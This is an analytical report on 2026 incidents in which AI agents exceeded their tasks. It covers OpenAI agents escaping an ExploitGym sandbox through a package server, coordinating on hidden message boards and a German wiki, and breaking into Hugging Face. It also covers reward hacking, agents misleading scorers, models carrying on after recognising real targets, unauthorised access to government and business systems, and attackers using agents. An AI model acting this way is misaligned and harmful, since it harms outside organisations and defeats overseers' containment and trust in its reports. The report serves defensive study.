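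The agents could probably have replaced some of the links in this path. They had 14 users' credentials and needed only one that worked. They also passed requests through public web tools, and in May other OpenAI agents had built a relay on Hugging Face's own application-hosting service. If Modal's customer had required a login, the agents might well have found another base. Closing either end of the path would have done more than securing any one bystander, because the package server was the agents' main way out of the test and dataset processing was the way into Hugging Face's production systems.

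In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) blames the design of the test environment. He argues that giving supposedly isolated agents a shared component with network access was a familiar failure of segregation. He points out that designers of modern web browsers assume an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox, so they add other defences to limit the damage.

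His criticism fits the history of the package server. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the June takeover, but agents were online again within two days. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), a developer's commentary on Hugging Face's timeline, reports that JFrog's release notes eventually listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. When a server has that many undiscovered flaws, fixing each one after agents find it is a poor way to contain agents whose task is to find flaws.

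It is less clear how much the attack depended on the agents' ability. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy, and that much of the attack after the initial break-in relied on exposed service credentials. Hugging Face similarly concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

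This describes the later stages well but the escape less well, because the agents found and exploited several unknown flaws in a commercial product. That is far more sophisticated than exploiting the weak passwords and open services in the Irregular incidents, and better password habits at the affected organisations would not have prevented it. But the agents could use those flaws to get online only because OpenAI had placed the server between them and the internet.

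### Containment and redesign

Hugging Face had already shut the agents out when OpenAI began to contain them, but on July 19 agents were still extending their control over OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs that day and had blocked the test entirely by July 20. Responders disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

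OpenAI then changed its sandbox environment to block the route. It initially denied all outbound network access to the workloads there, required each to run in a small virtual machine, and removed Artifactory. The removal went further than the July 5 repairs because agents could no longer relay traffic through undiscovered flaws in the server. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model and of models derived from it.

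OpenAI's new architecture assumes that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through an intermediary, so policy now forbids the package-server route. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster enforce separate network limits, so an agent that gets past one set is still restricted by the other. The company is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Agents did roughly that on July 19, when they created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

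The board needs a different fix because agents can exchange messages through any shared service that stores what they write, even one without internet access. OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels and to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services.

Much of this work was unfinished when OpenAI described it in August, and it published no test results for the new design. The design keeps one intermediary, a service that supplies cached internet content, which some workloads may still use. Lower-risk workloads may also fetch live pages through it with case-by-case approval. In May, agents used OpenAI's existing service of this kind to write to Hugging Face with other people's credentials, so the new service will need to limit what agents can send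 as well as what they can read.

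## Why agents go beyond their task

Tighter containment limits what agents can reach, but it doesn't explain why a minority of agents in a test attack other organisations' systems. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Investigators have proposed three main causes. An agent may believe that the real world is part of the exercise, its task may be impossible to solve as intended, or its training may have rewarded persistence and shortcuts. Most well-documented cases involve more than one of these.

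### Mistaking the real world for the exercise

In a capture-the-flag task, the operator tells the agent to attack a target, so attacking is correct behaviour as long as the target is fictional. An agent that mistakes a real company for the fictional one can do harm while following its instructions. This mistake is easy to make because, as Anthropic points out, simulated networks are lifelike, so a realistic-looking target doesn't clearly show that the agent has left the exercise. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also cited a false belief to explain why its models exploited a real website during one of Irregular's tests.

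Anthropic's July account describes three models that each responded differently to signs that a target was real. If agents went beyond their task only because they wrongly believed a target wasn't real, they would stop on learning that it was.

In all four of its runs against the same business, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the systems were real. In two of them, it then argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop the attack for that reason in any of the four runs.

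Claude Mythos 5 considered early on whether it was on the real internet, but reached the wrong conclusion. It wrote that if it was, publishing its malicious package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. The date may have looked staged because a model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model. Mythos 5 never revisited the question, and when automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

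For most of its run, Anthropic's internal research model also treated the machines it reached as simulated. Then it found that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge. It concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic says even this model went further than it should have.

Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models and the research model the newest. Anthropic says the results are consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but rightly warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents. Each model had a different task and met different evidence at a different point in its run. Mythos 5 and the research model contributed one run each, and a second run of either might have ended differently. Anthropic also found these cases by looking for intrusions, so it would have missed any run in which an older model noticed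 it had internet access and stopped before doing harm. A fair comparison would put every model in the same situation many times. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a comparison on three OpenAI models, the newest behaved worst.

METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so false belief hardly explains the attack.

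### Tasks that cannot be solved as intended

Many of those agents had a task that nobody could have completed. ExploitGym had said that a fraction of its tasks might be impossible. Some of the flaws it specifies may not be exploitable, and a benchmark's designers can't always tell which.

OpenAI checked its own results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or about 22 per cent, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent that keeps failing cannot easily tell the difference.

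More time also makes agents more likely to go beyond their task, because an agent that can't solve it keeps searching with fewer legitimate ideas left to try. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that the longer they could work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and end up on the message board. Participation in the board rose with reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much a model reasons about a problem. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products offer, to find the upper limit of its models' ability, so agents had plenty of time to work on tasks with no honest solution.

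An unsolvable task doesn't make misconduct inevitable. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly among tens of thousands of agents, thousands of them must have had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 took part in the main board. Some of the others may never have found it.

Removing impossible tasks would help, but in a new benchmark nobody yet knows which ones they are. OpenAI has the same difficulty in training, where unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors can make a solvable task impossible.

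### What training rewarded

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer grades the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to a high grade more likely. If the scorer checks only the result, it rewards a shortcut as much as honest work. Earning the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, and it submitted that copy as its answer. The answer matched exactly, so the agent received a reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

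OpenAI's later review found that such shortcuts became more common over the training runs that contributed to the July incident. Most were mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. They are hard to train away because customers often want an agent to find a quicker route.

Broken training tasks taught agents a more dangerous habit of probing their environment for ways around obstacles. One task required an agent to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing also increased during one of the training runs for the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Training had already rewarded that model for getting around such obstacles before it attempted ExploitGym's impossible tasks.

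OpenAI had also trained the model to persist and to work with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents learned to communicate through improvised channels even when their official collaboration tool was off. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. This may explain why METR found agents risking failure on their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others, which a simple drive for reward does not explain.

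OpenAI's evidence is a plausible mechanism and several measures that rose during training. But OpenAI reviewed the training records after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and many things change in a model during training. Measuring how much the rewards contributed would require training a similar model without them. The tendency is not confined to one experimental model, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

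### The British tests

AISI has run two tests that bear on all three causes, one on the live internet and one in a simulation.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' classifiers. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

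| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

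Mythos 5 may well be more prone to this than the other models, but the test is weaker evidence of that than the table implies. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. The five models with clean records averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would have a fair chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine runs.

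The test also shows that agents can go out of scope even when they have the instructions they need to solve the task properly. Only some of the runs had a prompt error that led agents to believe, wrongly, that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence and partly to its own choices, including its failure to tell agents not to use the open internet for attacks or deception. Its findings on false belief were mixed, and it could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

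AISI ran the second test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. The classifiers were off again, but this time the whole environment, including the internet, was simulated. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

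Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the agent started after legitimate approaches had run out. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. Part of the gap between the models may reflect Astra's greater skill at completing attacks. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

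Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is an improvement only if the agent waits for an answer from someone with the authority to approve the action.

In AISI's view, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. It is hard to know which way this would change the result. An agent that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the harm as imaginary, as the newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulation.

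OpenAI's own tests rank Astra and Sol the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may stay within its scope in most settings but exceed it when a long attack has stalled. If so, OpenAI's finding of zero is weak evidence about the situation that AISI tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on September 9, similarly concedes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

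### Faulty tests or misaligned models

Anthropic at first attributed its incidents more to the test set-up than to its models' alignment, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend. It said the models had drawn an arguably reasonable conclusion from the false statement about the internet. It also saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

An agent with no goals of its own can still be misaligned, because it can pursue exactly the goal it was given by means that its operator would never have accepted. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls the conduct in AISI's first test "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. The agent in that test was only trying to solve the cyber range.

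The strongest argument for blaming the set-up is that a sealed network prevents an agent from reaching outside systems, however it was trained. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and says that explicit limits on internet use had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

But the set-up can't explain why agents behaved differently under the same conditions, or why some continued after recognising that a system was real or out of scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to permit only the listed local systems. Anthropic has since accepted that its models were partly at fault, and AISI titled its October follow-up *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

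OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned, but attributes the July attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. The combination may have been rare, but its parts were not, since more than a fifth of the benchmark was unsolved and OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to persist. Agents from other laboratories also went out of scope that summer, without a message board of comparable scale.

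Test environments will also continue to have faults. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran a later test, called Zero Energy, with the internet off, but a misconfiguration gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended. Nobody outside was at risk this time. If even an evaluator that has just been through an incident makes such mistakes, developers need models that behave acceptably when the environment is faulty.

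### Answers or the scorer

Investigators also disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Hugging Face also thought they were looking for the answers. METR's two investigators and their colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the ExploitGym scorer worked.

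According to METR, agents had a general way of producing the flags for their tasks within hours of setting up the message board. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. They broke into another company to learn about this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not actually implemented. METR also found that agents tried to mislead the automated scorer about how they had obtained their results.

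Some evidence also supports OpenAI's reading. On July 8, agents asked on the board for public material about the exercises, and they later took private benchmark files from Hugging Face. Taking these files is consistent with either motive, since they could contain solutions or clues to the scoring.

METR's explanation seems better for the coordinated attack. Most of the tasks on the board had never been solved by any model, and if a flaw can't be exploited, there is no working solution to steal. METR's team also read the agents' own discussions, although it had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse much of the material. About 700 agents were involved, so both motives were probably present.

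The reason an agent goes beyond its task affects what its operator should do. Keeping solutions off the internet would deter an agent that is looking for them, but would do little about one that is trying to find out how it will be graded. Telling agents how the scorer works might have removed that second reason for the attack, but could also have made the scorer easier to exploit. Giving agents an accepted way to report that a task is impossible would avoid that risk.

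### How far prompts and harnesses help

OpenAI's most reassuring result is that attacks on off-limits infrastructure were less than 1 per cent as frequent with its production prompt and harness as with the lighter, more generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

Other organisations' results support the direction of the effect. A forceful prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. But Mythos 5 followed a reminder much less often when it came a few turns earlier, and Astra sometimes didn't follow AISI's rewritten scope. Those tests varied only the instructions. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so its figure can't be attributed to either change alone.

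The size of the effect is much less certain. OpenAI says the rate "can" fall this far, which describes a favourable result, not necessarily a typical one. OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the harness for Codex, its coding product, in another. It also ran the test on ExploitGym tasks, so the result may not hold for a customer's agent doing different work.

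OpenAI also recommends that Codex users have a second model review actions that need elevated permissions. The reviewer can block an action or ask the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the July incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent remembering an instruction, but an agent may need only one action that the reviewer misses.

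How much a fall to 1 per cent helps also depends on how many agents are running. If it had applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. They would have had far less help from one another, but one agent was enough to find the first weakness in Hugging Face's dataset processing.

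## Agents with internet access that exceed their task

Operators give many agents internet access for research, training or ordinary work, so these agents don't need to escape a sandbox to reach outside systems. Such an agent can still enter a system without authorisation. For example, a website may refuse its request for information, or the data may be missing. While looking for another way to get the information, the agent may find a password in a public file or a flaw in a website, and use it.

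### The Medicare statistics portal

The intrusion at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took place on June 18, 2026, US time (early June 19 in Australia). According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. One internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending.

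Information Age, citing documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate statistics, which refused its request for information. But the agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It then created a small test file and read it back, which showed that it could also write to the server. The test file did no known harm.

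OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no sign that the model reached individual patients' records, other personal details or credentials, deleted data, or kept lasting access. Australian officials also said that the portal contained no individual patient records. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw on September 15, but the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, so the description of what the agent did comes from OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said only that the evidence then available showed no broader compromise of the network.

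The published accounts don't identify the non-public files or the contents of the settings. They also don't cover the agent's reasoning between the refusal and its first instruction to the server, which would be the best evidence of whether it understood that it was breaking in.

The agent had good reason to visit the portal, an obvious place to look up Medicare spending, but it exceeded its task by what it did there. A list of permitted websites would probably have included the portal, so an agent's scope has to cover actions as well as systems.

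Officials said that the model also interacted with three other Australian government sites, and that it accessed only public information it was authorised to see. The failed attempt on the health institute doesn't necessarily contradict their statement, because the agent gained no access. But a government that counts only successful access will undercount attempts.

### US government sites

OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents did more than it had asked while searching US federal websites. Judging by the Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), these incidents were milder than the Australian one.

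In an incident involving the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data, but gathered only public information. A developer key is a code that identifies the program requesting the data. Many public data services give one to anybody who registers, mainly to track use. If these keys were of that kind, the agents gained little they couldn't have got by registering, although the keys still weren't theirs. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, citing the German newspaper Bild, reports instead that agents used publicly available credentials at the Census Bureau. The two reports may describe the same incident, and according to both, the agents obtained only public data.

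Agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet, although OpenAI had not asked them to post anything. This did not compromise the SEC, whose spokesperson said that no non-public information was accessed.

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the more serious allegation that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The department found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases, which is consistent with either a failed attack or no attack. This is the only reported break-in attempt among the US incidents, and its operator is unconfirmed. None of the incidents involved a confirmed entry into a non-public system.

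Agents can burden an outside organisation without breaking into it. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it as a message board, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Whether this counts as unauthorised access depends on whom the wiki allowed to edit, but its owners plainly did not intend this use.

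### Business records in India

The Indian cases, by contrast, involve confirmed access to confidential data. India's national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), described them in a notice of October 15, 2026, in its *Advisories*. Several AI developers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The models had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. In each case, they went beyond what their task authorised. The notice also covers a separate criminal campaign.

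CERT-In did not say whether the developers intended all of these models to be online, so some of the cases may belong with the mistakenly open connections at Irregular. It named three sources of access that the models used to get in.

Application configuration means the settings that a program reads when it starts, which often include a database's address and password. If the owner leaves the settings file on a public web server, or builds the password into an app that customers download, anyone who looks can find the password.

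Public code repositories have a similar problem, made worse because they keep earlier versions of files. If a programmer uploads a file containing a key and later deletes it, the key remains available in those earlier versions. The owner therefore has to cancel the key, issue a new one and purge the old one from the repository's history, as CERT-In recommends according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026).

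A cloud role is a set of permissions that a cloud service attaches to a user or program. Some apps let each visitor's device talk directly to a rented database, using a key that the owner deliberately gives to every visitor. This is safe if the role behind the key lets visitors read only their own records. If the role is too broad, any visitor can use the key to access everyone's records. CERT-In advises owners to test what an anonymous visitor can read and write.

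The agency also observed agents finding the same exposed credential again and reusing it in separate operations. Any number of agents may find an exposed password independently, because it does not take the rare skill needed to discover some flaws. An operator that stops one run therefore does not protect the password's owner from later runs.

The Indian Express reports two examples from a senior government official, who named OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers involved. Neither company responded to the newspaper's request for comment. In one case, agents found an Indian company's passwords stored in plain text.

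In the other, agents doing research with information supplied by an American company ended up in systems linked to an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, and accessed sensitive information belonging to the firm. The firm had done backend work for the American company. The newspaper doesn't report what in the American data led the agents there, but contractors' work often leaves addresses, account names and passwords in a client's files, so a link of that kind is likely. The Indian firm was exposed because a former client shared data, which could have happened without the firm ever dealing with the AI developer.

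### Reports from ordinary businesses

AI laboratories ran most of these agents, but agents with internet access or company logins are now common in other firms and among private users. Reports about them up to December 2026 include far more attempts and internal leaks than intrusions into other organisations.

The clearest case of an agent affecting an outsider is minor. ABC News reported in August that an Australian user's AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had approved neither the method nor its effect on the other customer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, issued advice based on that report.

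*Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, published by Cybernews, describes two Grok Bot agents, made by xAI, that sent 31 requests over five days for access to accounts at NewCore, a security company. The accounts included email, calendars and code repositories. An employee had turned down an agent's offers of recurring tasks four times in one afternoon, but the requests resumed the next morning. NewCore's gateway, which requires a person to approve each request, blocked all 31. xAI attributed the requests to a background feature that checks connected accounts without being asked. It has since let organisations turn the feature off, but leaves it on by default. The requests look more like the result of a poor product decision than an agent's attempt to get past an obstacle.

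NordLayer, another security vendor, observed a coding assistant whose project instructions directed it to get one access token from a settings file. The file also held production passwords and credentials for two other systems. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant collected all the settings stored on the computer, which exposed more passwords.

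Neither vendor's case involved entry into another organisation, and both vendors stand to gain from such findings. Still, NordLayer's example shows how easily an agent doing routine work can end up with credentials it doesn't need. No intrusions by ordinary firms' agents are known, but this is only weak evidence that such intrusions are rare. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of past runs, and few businesses could attempt a similar review.

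### A credential is not permission

A login system checks only the credential, so a successful login doesn't show that the owner wanted this particular holder to have it. Permission is the owner's decision about who may do what, and an owner who leaves a password in a public file by mistake hasn't given permission to whoever finds it. In the case of the over-broad cloud role, the owner did mean to grant access, but not to every customer's records.

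Having a password also doesn't give an agent permission to use it for every task. At the firm that NordLayer observed, the engineer wanted the assistant to use one token for one job, and the other passwords in the file were for other jobs. People also can't give permission that isn't theirs to give. The American company could let an AI developer use its own data, but it could not authorise anyone to enter the Noida firm's systems.

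People usually understand from context which ways of completing a task are acceptable. An accountant who finds a supplier's password in an old file knows not to log in with it, even if the supplier's records would complete the accounts. An agent may have much less context. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems. If the operator specifies only the result, the agent has to work out which means are acceptable.

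An agent trained to persist sees little in its ordinary work that distinguishes a clever solution from an intrusion. Programmers routinely expect agents to find a token in a settings file and use it, and a token meant for the agent looks the same as one that isn't. Agents also meet many refusals that they should work around, such as an expired login or a wrong address. When a credential works and the data arrives, the result looks like progress on the task.

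This explanation fits exposed credentials better than it fits the Medicare case. An exposed key might have been meant for the agent that found it. In the Medicare case, the agent made a server run instructions after the portal had refused its request, which no normal research task calls for.

### Three controls on one chain

An invented example shows where an operator can intervene. A furniture wholesaler asks an agent to report how long its deliveries took last year. The agent can search the web and read the wholesaler's files, but the records for March are missing. It finds an old settings file with the address and password for the database of a contractor that once handled the deliveries. The agent connects, logs in and copies the March records, along with those of the contractor's other clients.

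A narrow credential stops the chain at the search. The wholesaler gives the agent its own login, which can read only delivery records and expires when the task ends. The agent can't open the old settings file, so it never reads the password. CERT-In recommends a short-lived, limited identity like this for each run.

If the agent finds the password anyway, perhaps in a public repository, a stated scope still applies to what it does next. The task might limit the agent to the operator's delivery records and the carriers' public tracking pages, allow it to log in only with its own credentials, and require it to report missing records as missing. An agent that follows these instructions leaves March blank and explains why. CERT-In wants operators to define the permitted systems and actions in every task and "treat everything else as out of scope", according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI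 agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*.

An allow-list works even if the agent ignores the scope, because the network blocks every destination that isn't on the list. The contractor's database isn't on it, so the connection fails and the agent can't use the password. CERT-In advises developers to enforce limits this way and not to rely on instructions alone, which is sensible given how unevenly models followed reminders and rewritten scopes in the tests by Anthropic and AISI.

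Each control has gaps. The narrow login doesn't stop an agent from using passwords it finds on the open web. An allow-list can't distinguish proper from improper use of a permitted site, and OpenAI's agents wrote to Hugging Face in May through a channel that OpenAI had provided. A short allow-list is also hardly practical for a research agent that may need any page on the web.

CERT-In also recommends ending a run automatically if the agent discovers or uses an unauthorised credential. This would stop the wholesaler's agent after it found the password but before it used it. It could also interrupt a lot of harmless work, because code and settings files often contain passwords. For tests, developers can avoid part of the problem by supplying synthetic credentials, which don't give access to any real system if an agent misuses them. This is another CERT-In recommendation reported in NDTV's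 *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*.

The contractor could also have prevented this by cancelling the password when the work ended or by limiting it to the wholesaler's own records. It can't count on every former client to run agents carefully.

The three controls would have helped less in the Medicare case. The agent used no credential, and any reasonable allow-list for research on Australian medical spending would have included the portal. The remaining measures were a clear instruction to stop when refused, which the agent might not have followed, and a filter on what it could send to the sites it visited. Only repairing the server would have prevented every operator's agents from using the opening.

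## Deliberate attacks carried out with agents

In a deliberate attack, the operator is the attacker and has no reason to limit the agent with narrow credentials, a stated scope or an allow-list. Most of the controls that would have restrained a laboratory's or a wholesaler's agent are therefore absent.

The attacker picks the victims, or at least sets the rule the agent uses to pick them. The attacker also wants to stay hidden, so nobody on the operator's side will come forward afterwards, as the researcher did at WorkOS. The model's developer, which was often the operator in the earlier cases, is now a third party. If the attacker uses the model through the developer's own service, the developer has records of the requests and may notice the misuse before any victim does, but it sees nothing if the attacker downloads a model and runs it privately.

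### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that attackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

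The attackers had built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, finding flaws, testing stolen credentials and sorting data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the human review took five to twenty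 minutes.

The percentage is less precise than it looks. Anthropic derived it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't say what it counted as a unit of work. It also couldn't see what the attackers did without Claude, such as building the framework. People can do a small share of the work and still have most of the control. By Anthropic's account, the attack moved on to exploitation only after a person had approved it, so Claude was autonomous only between approvals.

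Claude also often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This may partly explain why they broke into only a handful of their 30 targets, although good defences would explain that too.

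### What outsiders could verify

Anthropic used its own usage data to establish that an agent was at work. At the peak, the attackers' accounts made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, faster than any person could type. The model took in far more data than it produced as text, which fits sorting stolen files better than giving advice to a reader.

This is good evidence that software was driving Claude, but weaker evidence of what happened inside the victims' networks, and it does not show who the attackers were. Anthropic did not name the victims, list network addresses or file signatures that other defenders could look for in their own logs, or publish its grounds for linking the group to the Chinese state.

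In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, Jones (2025) reported that some people online had criticised the account as vague. She also argued that such disclosures help to sell Claude, because the hackers' choice of it over a Chinese model advertises its lead. This commercial benefit is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't justify disbelieving the account, since a company can profit from a true story.

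Anthropic's report only partly answers the criticism. Anthropic concedes that it can see only how people use Claude, and says it notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, which may therefore hold the missing evidence. It may also have had good reasons to withhold details, since victims often don't want publicity and the attackers mostly used common open-source tools, whose traces would also turn up in legitimate security tests. Neither reason explains why Anthropic published no grounds for blaming China.

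Outside investigators have since documented a similar use of Claude. According to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, the security company Gambit Security found that a hacker had used Claude for about a month to find flaws in government networks and write programs to exploit them. Claude refused at first but eventually complied. Gambit's findings make Anthropic's general claim more credible but don't confirm anything about GTG-1002.

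### The PaperCut campaign

The evidence is much stronger for a campaign that began on August 31, 2026, and targeted PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage and charge for printing. PaperCut's maker had published a security advisory four days earlier. An attacker, probably a Russian speaker, compared the repaired version with the old one to develop a way into servers still running the old version.

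GreyNoise, a security company that uses its own sensors to attract and study attackers' traffic, reports that the attacker used hundreds of agents. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex harness but used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a victim's server in just under four hours. About two hours later, the attacker became a domain administrator there, with control over the accounts and computers in the organisation's Windows network. The full campaign started the next morning and got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By September 2, the agents had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that ran them. Education accounted for 204 of the installations, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are schools and universities.

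These figures count break-ins to print servers, and most went no further than the server or the credentials on it. The agents collected credentials from 280 installations, but the attacker became domain administrator at only 12 organisations. This took between five and 144 minutes from the first access, and seven minutes at one of the organisations, a US high school. The attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in, so the low total doesn't show that the other networks were secure enough to stop the attacker. The total of 12 may also be slightly wrong, because GreyNoise's timeline places the first of these takeovers in Australia, but its breakdown by country shows none there.

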